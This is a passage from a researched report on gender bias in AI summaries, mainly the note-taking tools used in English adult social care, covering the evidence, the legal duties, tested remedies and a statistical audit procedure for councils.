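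Some evidence is more favourable. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that pretrained models given detailed backstories based on life interviews agreed well with earlier human studies, though the method is less reliable for minority groups. Bickley, an economist, describes a study in *Nature* in which models predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. But predicting an average result is easier than predicting how women's responses will differ from men's. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models could reproduce the direction of an effect but could not reliably reproduce its size or how much it varied between groups.

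Models do not always favour men's opinions by default. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a GPT model without a persona agreed with women's answers to an international values survey considerably more than with men's. The model may therefore be a better guide to women's most common opinions, but this result does not show that it can represent women who hold other views.

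### The objection from speaking for others

Wang and colleagues also object to replacing women even if the simulation is accurate, because people with more power have often spoken for marginalised groups and put their own priorities first. For example, carers and relatives of autistic people may call for medical treatment, while autistic people prefer practical accommodations and less stigma. A simulated interview similarly leaves the researcher in control of the conversation. A real woman can reject the question, raise a subject nobody had considered or complain about how the researcher uses her answer.

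The objection is strongest for questions about what it is like to be a woman, because women's own experience is the evidence. It is weaker for tasks such as labelling sentences, where gender makes little difference. Pew Research Center similarly holds that the point of a poll is to ask real people what they think, though it accepts that AI may get better at imitating their answers.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulated data could complement human data and help researchers pilot large policy changes. Wang and colleagues also accept simulation for some purposes, such as pilot studies, research that would otherwise cost too much, and work that might expose participants to distressing material.

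This reply is reasonable when the findings still come from women's own answers. A researcher who uses a model to find a confusing question and then interviews women has not replaced them. But a pilot with simulated women can also influence what the researcher asks later. If the simulated women never mention harassment on buses, the researcher may leave it out of the questionnaire, and real women will have less chance to raise it. Interviewing a few women before choosing the questions, and including an open question in the final survey, would reduce this risk.

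## Evidence from systems in use

Many councils in England use language models in adult social care, mostly to turn recorded conversations into case notes. There is no evidence that any council has used Gemma, the model that played down women's needs in Rickman's experiment. No known study has compared the notes that a tool in use writes about women with those it writes about men. The evidence from real services covers how common the tools are, what errors staff have caught and how carefully they check the notes.

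### Uptake and tasks

By August 2025, more than half of England's councils were using language models to support social workers, according to *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), the London School of Economics' announcement of Rickman's study. Parker (2026), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities used the same transcription tool in 2025. That would be 56 per cent of the 153 English councils responsible for adult social care, but some of the 85 may be elsewhere in Britain.

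An earlier survey, the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), found that 44 per cent of councils using or exploring AI had used it in adult health and social care. Only a third of English councils took part, and councils interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

A typical tool records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a summary for the social worker to edit. Camden Council in London tells residents in *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* that it has agreed built-in prompts with the supplier to extract the relevant parts of each conversation. Inclusion bias could arise here if the model treats different facts as relevant for women and for men. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) also lists translation, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support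 as uses of AI.

The models Rickman tested summarised notes that a social worker had already written. A transcription tool works from the conversation, so how the woman talks may also affect the summary. The tool also selects some of the information that the social worker used to select. His results could therefore overstate or understate the bias in these tools, even if a council used the same model.

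Councils adopt the tools mainly to save time. In a pilot in Swindon, the average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. The Department of Health and Social Care presents both as benefits. The shorter conversation is less clearly a benefit, because it might leave a woman less time to mention that she can no longer climb her stairs. Some of the saving may come from not stopping to take notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said note-taking had taken up 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings there. But a 40 per cent saving would cut a 90-minute conversation only to 54 minutes, not to 30.

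In Britain, 98 per cent of GPs have access to AI transcription through the Accurx platform, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Christian charity CARE. The figure does not show how many GPs use it or whether the notes describe women and men differently. There is no known gender audit of the tools in use that summarise public consultations, employee feedback or news.

### The models behind the tools

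Newcastle is one of the councils that have published details of their tool. According to Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a record from December 2025, the tool uses Deepgram to transcribe speech, with OpenAI's Whisper as a fallback, and an OpenAI language model to write the summaries. The council does not name the OpenAI model. Rickman did not test any OpenAI model, so his results for Gemma and Llama 3 are poor evidence about Newcastle's notes.

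The record covers up to 6,000 hours of conversations over 12 months. It gives the supplier's figure of 98 per cent for transcription accuracy but no figure for the summaries. A model could omit a fall from the summary even if the transcript were perfect. The council mentions people with strong accents or atypical language under unfair outcomes, but not gender. It completed a data protection impact assessment in October 2025 and has not published it online.

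Most councils don't have to disclose even this much. Newcastle published its record under the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, which is compulsory for central government departments but only encouraged for other public bodies, at least in the 2025 version. According to the LSE announcement, it is unclear which models councils use. A supplier can also change the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name, so a record may go out of date.

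### Errors that social workers have found

The most detailed independent evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on social care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings at a webinar. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for improving children's care, published the transcript in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

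Most interviewees said that the tools saved time, and many felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. But even enthusiastic users had found errors. One draft recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, which the social worker removed before saving the note. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or described children in language that one social worker called "horrific".

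Some drafts included trivial details at the expense of important ones. In Bruff's example, the draft mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted it to focus on parents whose arguments were distressing their child. A reader who had not been there might not realise how serious the arguments were. This resembles the problem in Gemma's summaries of women's notes, but neither Bruff nor Parker compares errors about women with errors about men.

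The interviews cannot show how often errors occur. Bruff said that councils' own evaluations tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records, partly because many councils cannot afford to do more. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the Institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

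Errors in AI drafts also do not prove that records have become worse. Social workers leave things out too, especially when they write up a visit hours later. Morgan said that his council's records had become more detailed since it adopted Magic Notes, although he had chosen the tool himself. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool, despite its errors, may produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. If social workers already understate women's needs, a biased model might make this worse, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Comparing AI notes about women only with AI notes about men would not show which.

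### How carefully people check

Councils and suppliers rely on social workers to correct the drafts. In the Institute's interviews, some social workers spent about two minutes looking for obvious mistakes, while others checked every line and saved no time. No interviewee reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' records. Either these interviewees checked more carefully than their colleagues, or people miss their own errors more easily than other people's.

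Discussions with councils a year later suggest that the problem remains. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises a session with 54 people from councils and social care, four discussions with suppliers and two with other organisations in the sector. Participants widely supported human review but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy service. They worried that a fluent summary could hide omissions and influence a social worker's judgement. They also wanted to know whether the tools affect groups such as women and men differently, which suggests they did not have this information. Lacey presents the paper as a briefing, not formal research, and it records concerns rather than measured effects.

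The public also cares whether social workers check AI summaries. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, studied attitudes to the tools in assessments of care needs. In an experiment that Meers described at the CELCIS webinar, English carers read about an assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of checking. The tool with no mention of checking scored much worse on almost every measure of fairness. The checked tool scored better than handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as an individual. The experiment did not test how well checking works.

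Gender bias is also harder to catch than an invented fact, as Parker points out. If a draft wrongly mentions suicide, a social worker can recognise that nobody brought it up. But if a draft says that Mrs Hall "has some difficulty with the stairs", the social worker may accept it as a reasonable description, because they do not see what the model would have written about Mr Hall. Even someone who corrects every factual error could miss a pattern that appears only across hundreds of notes.

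Checking becomes even harder once the recording is deleted. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a parent later denies having said something in the notes, a family court cannot listen to the conversation to settle the dispute. JUSTICE also warns that someone could falsely dispute an accurate record because no recording exists to contradict them. Newcastle's supplier may keep its data for up to 120 days. Under either arrangement, a woman who first sees her file a year later would be too late to check it against the recording.

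### From a softened note to a decision

A softened note can reduce the care a woman receives only if several things happen in turn. Researchers have observed only some of these steps, and never the whole sequence in one case.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model describes a woman's needs more mildly than a man's | Observed in Rickman's experiment with Gemma |
| A council's tool does the same | Unknown |
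| The social worker does not correct the wording | Inferred; interviews show that some people check only briefly |
| The note enters her record and informs decisions about her care | Observed as normal practice in Newcastle, but not for a note known to be biased |
| Someone reading the note underestimates her needs | Inferred |
| She receives less care than a man with the same needs | Inferred |

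The fourth step is well documented. In Newcastle, staff copy the edited summary into the council's case management system, where it informs assessments, care planning and follow-up. The last two steps are plausible because councils award care according to need, as Rickman points out, though he says only that women could receive less support.

Under England's 2015 eligibility regulations, an adult qualifies for care if a physical or mental impairment or illness leaves them "unable to achieve" at least two outcomes on a list, with a significant effect on their wellbeing. The list includes keeping clean and using the home safely. "Unable" is one of the words Gemma used less often for women. The regulations also count people as unable if they can do something only with significant pain or at a risk to their safety. A summary that describes a woman as "able to maintain her personal care" could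 hide that pain or risk.

However, the law requires the council to assess the person, and an assessor can ask her how she manages. So the risk is probably greatest when the decision-maker has only the file. A tool could also overstate women's needs, which might bring them more care than they want.

### The equality duty in Britain

Councils have a legal duty to consider these risks whether or not anyone has shown that their tool is biased. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Sex is one of the characteristics it covers. The duty applies to all of a council's functions, including assessing people's care needs.

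In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the police had breached the duty because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not need proof that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not release the police from their duty. By the same reasoning, a council could not rely only on a supplier's assurance that its summaries are fair.

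The duty governs how an authority makes decisions and does not guarantee a fair result, so a council that properly considered the evidence could still choose an imperfect tool. In England, the law does not require a written equality impact assessment, although regulations in Scotland and Wales require listed authorities to assess the impact of their policies. A data protection assessment is no substitute for an equality assessment, because a tool can keep a woman's information secure and still understate her needs.

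Under the Act, advancing equality also involves taking steps to meet needs that differ between groups. A test with swapped pairs would not be enough to check this, because it cannot detect omissions that are the same for both genders but harm women more.

On 20 November 2026, the government published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), its first national guidance covering both adults' and children's services, but it is non-statutory and does not change these duties. Two other plans could make the equality duty easier to meet. In MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026), the ministry responsible for local government announced funding for a standard template that would combine data protection and equality assessments. The ministry also plans continuous automated checks of its own transcription tool for accuracy, summary quality and bias across protected characteristics,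 according to *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). Published results from those checks would fill part of the evidence gap, though the ministry is designing the tool with councils' housing services and not their social care teams.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to public services in EU countries and to suppliers that sell there, but not to an English council's use of a tool in England. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for possible biases and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system.

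Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

Whether a note-writing tool counts as high-risk is debatable. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, if they do not pose a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the decision. A supplier could argue that its tool only drafts notes and that a social worker decides. An opponent could reply that the wording of a note can affect the decision even when a person makes it. The legal question therefore depends partly on the same missing evidence about how much a softened summary changes what its reader decides.

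## Tests of remedies, and how to check a processing system for bias

A service can try to reduce gender bias at every step between the source text and the finished summary. Researchers have tested most remedies on decisions, such as whom to interview for a job, and only a few on summaries. In the tests on summaries, they mainly tried to balance political views, product opinions or the order of speakers, so the results may not hold for gender.

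### Choosing a model

The simplest remedy is to pick a model that shows little bias. Rickman found clear gender differences in Gemma's summaries and none in Llama 3's. Both models are free to download and similar in size, so switching would cost a council little. A service could use the 683 pairs of news articles in Mekky and colleagues' benchmark for a first comparison of other models, although care notes may give different results.

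Some models may need no further remedy. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 short texts, each giving arguments for and against a request, such as for a loan or parole. They varied the person's gender, age and background, in English and Dutch. The models summarised each text, a program masked the words that revealed who the person was, and the models then decided from the summary whether to grant the request. Gender made no significant difference to these decisions. When the models decided from the full texts instead, they tended to favour women if the text stated the person's gender. The null result for summaries is encouraging, but the texts averaged only 120 words, so there was little to omit.

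A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its bias. In *EQUITRIAGE*, five models rated the urgency of emergency patients, and the two that agreed best with hospital staff also tended to rate women as less urgent than otherwise identical men. GPT-4.1 Nano rated men and women almost equally, but it matched the staff's rating exactly in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of this apparent difference in accuracy may not be real, since the staff's own ratings may be biased.

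### Hiding gender in the source text

A program can replace names, titles and pronouns with neutral words before the model processes a document, then restore them afterwards. This is meant to hide people's gender from the model so that it cannot affect the output.

*EQUITRIAGE* tested this by removing each patient's name, gender and age. In the table, "pairs that differ" is the share of swapped pairs in which the two versions got different ratings. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent divided by the number in which the man was rated less urgent. Agreement with hospital staff is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Each cell gives the result with name, gender and age included, then with them removed.

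| Model | Pairs that differ | Ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7%, 0.5% | 1.34, 1.22 | 0.598, 0.584 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9%, 4.8% | 1.11, 0.99 | 0.458, 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%, 11.9% | 2.15, 1.00 | 0.535, 0.446 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7%, 13.5% | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.496, 0.456 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8%, 63.5% | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.436, 0.208 |

Hiding the patient's name, gender and age almost eliminated the differences for Gemini, with few drawbacks. DeepSeek's ratings still differed, but the two versions of a case appear to be identical once those details are hidden, so the remaining differences would be random. Its ratings seem to vary in about 12 per cent of cases even when the input is the same. Knowing the gender mainly affected which patient came off worse, and hiding it removed that imbalance. Mistral and Nemotron showed little gender effect to begin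 with.

The fall in agreement may overstate the effect of hiding gender, because age was removed too and it matters in triage. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed gender but not age, and still found a loss of accuracy. They asked five models whether patients should stay at home, see a clinician or have a test. Removing gender lowered accuracy by more than 12 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but by less than 4 for MedGemma. They had already excluded cases in which gender was relevant, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost just as much accuracy when they swapped the gender instead. Much of the loss therefore probably came from the rewording.

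Neither trial involved summaries, and no known study has measured whether hiding gender changes what a summary keeps.

The main argument against hiding gender is that it can remove facts that matter to someone's care. A note about a mastectomy, a pregnancy or a violent husband loses part of its meaning if the reader cannot tell that the patient is a woman. Neutral pronouns can also make it unclear whether "they" refers to the patient or her neighbour. Hiding gender removes more information in languages that mark it on adjectives and job titles. To hide it in French hospital notes, *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) reduced each patient's social history to a list of categories, many with only "yes" or "no" as the value, despite the loss of information. Such a list is reasonable in an experiment but would be useless as a care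 record.

A second argument is that the remaining words may still reveal the gender. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) reports that classifiers still learned other signs of gender after 20 gendered words were removed from patient notes. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, removed names and neutralised gendered words in 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical training programme. Their classifiers then identified the applicant's gender with up to 68 per cent accuracy, but always answering "man" would have been slightly more accurate, because 69 per cent of the letters were about men. Their list of the words that best predicted gender is more informative, and it includes "emotional" and "humanitarian" as signs that the applicant was a woman. Removing the most predictive words lowered accuracy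 by up to 5.5 per cent. The résumé experiment at Bocconi University offers stronger evidence, because its classifier was right 81 per cent of the time without names or pronouns.

The first argument is more serious, because a cue that a classifier can find won't necessarily affect a summary. Hiding gender suits documents where it is irrelevant, such as a complaint about a parking fine. In care notes, hiding gender is more certain to remove relevant facts than to bring a benefit, so a service would do better to leave it in and choose a model that treats gender-swapped pairs alike.

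### Balancing the posts in a summary

When a summary combines many people's posts, a service can control which posts go into it. In May 2026, Wanjari and colleagues published EquiSumm, which balances tweets by the gender they discuss, whoever wrote them. It works in four steps:

1. Use word lists and names to label each tweet as being about men, women, both or neither.
2. Convert each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the numbers for each group. Put any tweet with an uncertain label in the group with the closest average.
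3. Within each group, link tweets whose similarity is above 0.40, and rank highest those with the most and best-connected links.
4. Take the same number of top tweets from every group and join them together.

Wanjari and colleagues used 485 tweets about #MeToo and 934 about legalising abortion in the United States, but they give scores only for #MeToo. The score is the share of gendered words that are female minus the share that are male, so 0 means an even split. EquiSumm scored −0.05, while the methods they compared it with scored between +0.21 and +0.39, so those methods' summaries used more female words than male ones.

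EquiSumm therefore balanced the gendered words, but this does not show that it balanced the opinions. A method that selects tweets by their gendered words should do well on a count of them. The other methods' higher scores may even reflect the source accurately, since much of the #MeToo debate was about women's experiences. There is no score for the full set of tweets to compare them with. The researchers also did not test the quality of the summaries.

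The labels are a bigger problem. One tweet asking whether any woman with a background in biology had "cried victim" is labelled as female. EquiSumm could fill the female share of a summary with tweets like this and still score close to zero. It also favours tweets that resemble many others, so it would probably omit a rare experience.

*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a related method that balances the opinions themselves. The method sorts posts along several dimensions, selects a small balanced set and gives only that set to a language model. The paper reports high coverage with much less text to process, but does not deal with gender.

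### Instructing the model

Anyone who can edit the prompt can easily add an instruction to treat people equally. If it works, it does so by making some wordings or answers more likely than others, but the results are inconsistent.

Huijzer and Chen's most effective instruction combined rules about equality, the role of an unbiased expert and a step-by-step procedure. In decision tasks, it narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27 per cent on average. Huijzer and Chen also tried similar instructions on summaries, but did not report the effect because they had found so little bias to reduce.

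In *EQUITRIAGE*, telling Gemini to ignore demographic details lowered its ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing agreement. The same instruction hardly changed DeepSeek's ratio, and for GPT-4.1 Nano it raised the share of pairs that differed from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent. That increase may mean that the instruction drew attention to gender, or only that it made the ratings less stable. Running the same prompt with gender hidden would have distinguished these explanations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement for all five models, and Gemini then put 93 per cent of patients in the most urgent category. *DR.GAP* (2025) reports that adding examples of reasoning to the prompt reduced bias by 33 to 61 per cent, but on a different task, working out whom a pronoun refers to.

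Anti-bias instructions that work in a simple test can fail in realistic use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions on models that screened job applicants. The models showed little bias until the prompt included details such as a real company's description of its culture. They then favoured women and Black applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent between groups. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), an instruction not to prefer male authors had no reliable effect on which references the models chose, and sometimes made the bias worse.

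The most relevant trial on summaries is about speaking order. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, and most of the models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this, and GPT-5 represented speakers less accurately with the instruction than without it.

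Changing the procedure worked better. The models first summarised each speech on its own, under headings such as "issue", "position" and "proposal". They then summarised all the issues together, all the positions together and so on, and finally combined the results. According to the study's regression, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy score for a speaker in the middle of a debate from about 0.17 to 0.26, but lowered the score for the first speaker from about 0.46 to 0.38. The same procedure might help a summary include a fall that a social worker mentions halfway through a long file. Nobody has tested whether it narrows a gap between women and men.

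Huang and colleagues also ask the model to count how often each opinion appears before it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that this helps larger models cover minority opinions but works less dependably in smaller ones, which may not count reliably. The small models a council could run on its own computers may therefore benefit least.

### Fine-tuning

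Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples, so that fairer behaviour no longer depends on the prompt. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) had each model write three summaries of each set of posts: one using all the posts, one leaving out a few from the group that the first summary had over-represented, and one leaving out a few from the group it had under-represented. They then trained the model to prefer the fairest of the three to the least fair, giving more weight to examples that corrected its usual slant.

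They tested this on product reviews and tweets, and compared it with a prompt that asked for a fair summary. Unfairness is the coverage score from the bus-post example, so lower is better. A separate model compared the summaries with the original model's for factual accuracy, and the last two columns give the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Unfairness at first | With prompt | After tuning | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, tuning |
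|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.53 | −24 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.04 | −6 | +9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.78 | 4.15 | −51 | +9 |

Tuning reduced unfairness by 12 to 21 per cent without harming accuracy, while the prompt reduced it less and made the summaries worse. This is the best evidence for any remedy tested on summaries. However, the groups differed in their political views or opinions of a product, rather than gender. Human raters also agreed only moderately on which of two summaries was fairer (0.40, where 0 is chance agreement).

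A developer could adapt the method to care notes by rewarding a model when its summaries of a swapped pair keep the same facts. But the model could earn this reward by dropping the same needs for both genders, so the training would also have to reward keeping the facts. No known trial has done this.

*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses preference training to teach a model to reword biased sentences while keeping their meaning. This could help with a job advertisement but could do harm in a record of abuse, where a husband's sexist insult is part of the evidence.

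### Altering internal activations

Developers can also try to remove gender from the activations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations for texts about women and for texts about men. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that represents gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

> new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × u

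"Position" is how far the original activation lies along u. If the average position is 2 for texts about women and 6 for texts about men, every activation moves to position 4, and its other features stay the same.

In the hiring tests, the method brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 per cent for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for the Gemma 3 models. The researchers had found the directions using short invented texts, so the method's success on real résumés is encouraging.

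In other trials, the remedies did more damage. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a method on Llama 2 that reduced a classifier's accuracy in identifying gender, based on the model's activations, from 78.1 to 63.3 per cent. The accuracy for a person's profession also fell, by 6.7 percentage points. The equivalent in a care note would be losing a diagnosis along with the gender. The damage can be greater in prose than in yes-or-no answers. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a steered model's completion of the prompt "Women are not suitable for" avoided the stereotype but made no sense: "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998".

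The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a council that buys a finished tool would have to rely on the supplier. Summaries add a difficulty, because the model needs the person's gender to write "she" and to interpret a mention of a mastectomy.

### Checking the output against a list of facts

A service can list the facts the reader needs from the source text, then check whether each one appears in the summary. A person or a second model can do this check and restore any missing facts. This addresses omissions whatever their cause.

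The checker in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* works similarly. A model reads only the summary and writes down what each speaker said, and software compares the result with the speech. Three experts reviewed 30 of these extractions and judged 96 per cent of them accurate. At that rate, a checker would still get about 40 in every 1,000 facts wrong.

The comparison itself is weaker, because a fair paraphrase can lower the score almost as much as an omission. In an invented debate with three speakers, the average score fell from 0.77 to 0.51 when the summary left out one speaker, and to 0.56 when the summary was a fair paraphrase. Asking directly whether the summary mentions a specific point, such as the dizziness, avoids this problem. No known trial has measured whether such a check narrows a gender gap.

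A checker can also look for additions. *Acmite* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an answer only if it introduces irrelevant references to gender or a stereotype, and keeps references to gender that the task requires. In one example, a model broke a tie between two job candidates by inventing differences in creativity and analytical skill along gender lines. The corrected answer compared them on criteria relevant to the job. This method could catch the change from "neighbour" to "he", but it would not restore the omitted fall.

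### Human review

Human review relies on a person noticing what the model got wrong. The closest thing to a test of it is an experiment in which Hossain and colleagues had students use a deliberately biased model. The students removed less than a third of the model's gender gap in agentic language, though nobody had asked them to look for bias.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared models with ten doctors on cases in which most doctors gave the same advice before and after a change in the patient's gender or tone. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Choosing cases in which doctors had been consistent favours the doctors in this comparison. The doctors also judged each case from scratch rather than approving a fluent draft.

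Reviewers would probably catch more if they had the source text beside the summary and had to say what was missing. Because this check takes time that the tools are supposed to save, a service could reserve it for summaries that will inform a decision by someone who has never met the person described.

### An audit procedure

None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without testing, and the same remedy can help one model and harm another. A service can use the method below to test its own system, with or without a remedy. The results would also help a British council meet its equality duty.

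1. Take a random sample of real documents about women and men, including long ones. Keep them within the service's secure systems. Put documents that would not make sense with the gender changed in a separate set.
2. Make a swapped pair from each remaining document. Compare the two versions word by word, and have someone read a sample for changes that a program would miss. If the tool works from recordings, swap the transcripts. This tests the summaries but not the transcription.
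3. Before running the tool, have experienced staff list the facts in each document that bear on a decision. For Mrs Hall, these would include the falls, the stairs, the dizziness and her refusal of help with washing. Decide at this point how large a gap between women and men is acceptable, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the results.
4. Run both versions through the tool several times, with the same prompt and settings that staff use.
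5. Measure the noise floor by comparing repeated summaries of the same version. Include a version with a different name of the same gender.
6. Record whether each summary keeps each fact, softens it or leaves it out. Replace names and pronouns first, so that the scorers do not know whether they are reading about a woman or a man. Look at which gender loses more facts, as well as how often the two summaries differ.
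7. Ask women who use the service to read a sample of source texts and summaries, with consent and with identifying details removed. Ask what is missing or wrong before mentioning gender. Where possible, show people summaries of their own words.
8. Repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the settings, and keep a record of all three.

*EQUITRIAGE* shows why the limit should take account of the noise floor. The study decided in advance to treat differences in more than 5 per cent of pairs as greater than chance, and all five models exceeded that limit. It measured the noise directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4 per cent. If DeepSeek's ratings vary by chance in about 12 per cent of cases, it would have failed even without bias. A limit on the gap between women and men avoids this problem because random differences tend to cancel out.

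*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives a large-scale example of the reading in step 7. It collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and 4,500 evaluations of how well summaries represented opinions like these. A service needs far fewer, because the reading is meant to find kinds of error that the list of facts does not cover.

The audit needs to be repeated whenever the model changes, because a pass for one version is weak evidence about the next. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that biases were stable within each model but differed between models.

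### How many summaries an audit needs

Suppose that a tool keeps a needed fact in 80 per cent of summaries about men and 75 per cent of summaries about women. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an audit that compares separate documents needs this many summaries for each gender:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

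The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two rates, and the last is the size of the gap. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take many more summaries to detect. Detecting a fall from 80 to 78 per cent would take about 6,500 summaries per gender.

Swapped pairs usually reduce the number. Some facts are easy to keep because they open the note, and others are easy to lose because they appear in passing. With separate documents, the women's notes may happen to contain more of the second kind. In a swapped pair, both versions contain the same fact in the same place, so this source of variation disappears. Only pairs in which one summary keeps the fact and the other loses it provide information about the gap. If D is their share of all pairs, then:

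> pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − 0.05²) / 0.05²

If only the man's summary keeps the fact in 10 per cent of pairs, and only the woman's does in 5 per cent, D is 0.15 and the audit needs about 460 pairs. If the two summaries were no more alike than summaries of unrelated notes, D would be 0.35 and the audit would again need 1,090 pairs. A small pilot can estimate D.

These numbers assume one fact from each document. Summarising 46 pairs ten times each does not give the same information as summarising 460 pairs once, because the repeats share the same notes. Repeats help to measure the noise, but adding documents is a better way to test whether a result holds across the service.

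A nonsignificant result does not prove that a tool is fair. If an audit of 460 pairs found no gap, with D still at 0.15, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. A service that allows a gap of up to 5 points could accept that result, but one that allows only 2 points would need a larger sample.

### Documents that cannot be swapped

Rickman left out notes in which he could not swap the person's gender, and *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 4,577 visits related to pregnancy and childbirth. A service should not exclude such documents from its own checks, because a bad summary of one could do serious harm.

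The service can still check summaries of these notes against a list of facts. Staff who know the subject, such as domestic abuse workers or midwives, should write the lists and read every summary in the set. The service can then compare the share of facts kept with the share kept in summaries of other notes about women. A lower share would identify a problem to fix, but it would not prove gender bias, since these notes may be harder to summarise.

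Some documents have a rough equivalent for the other gender. For example, a note about a hysterectomy could be paired with one about prostate surgery that contains the same number of needs in the same order. Such pairs differ in more than gender, so the service should report them separately from gender-swapped pairs.

The set will often be small, which limits what a test that finds no omissions can show. If a tool keeps the most important fact in all of 60 notes, it could still omit that fact about 5 per cent of the time in wider use (roughly 3 divided by the number of notes tested). The service should therefore investigate every serious omission individually, and have someone read the full source text whenever a summary in this category will inform a decision.
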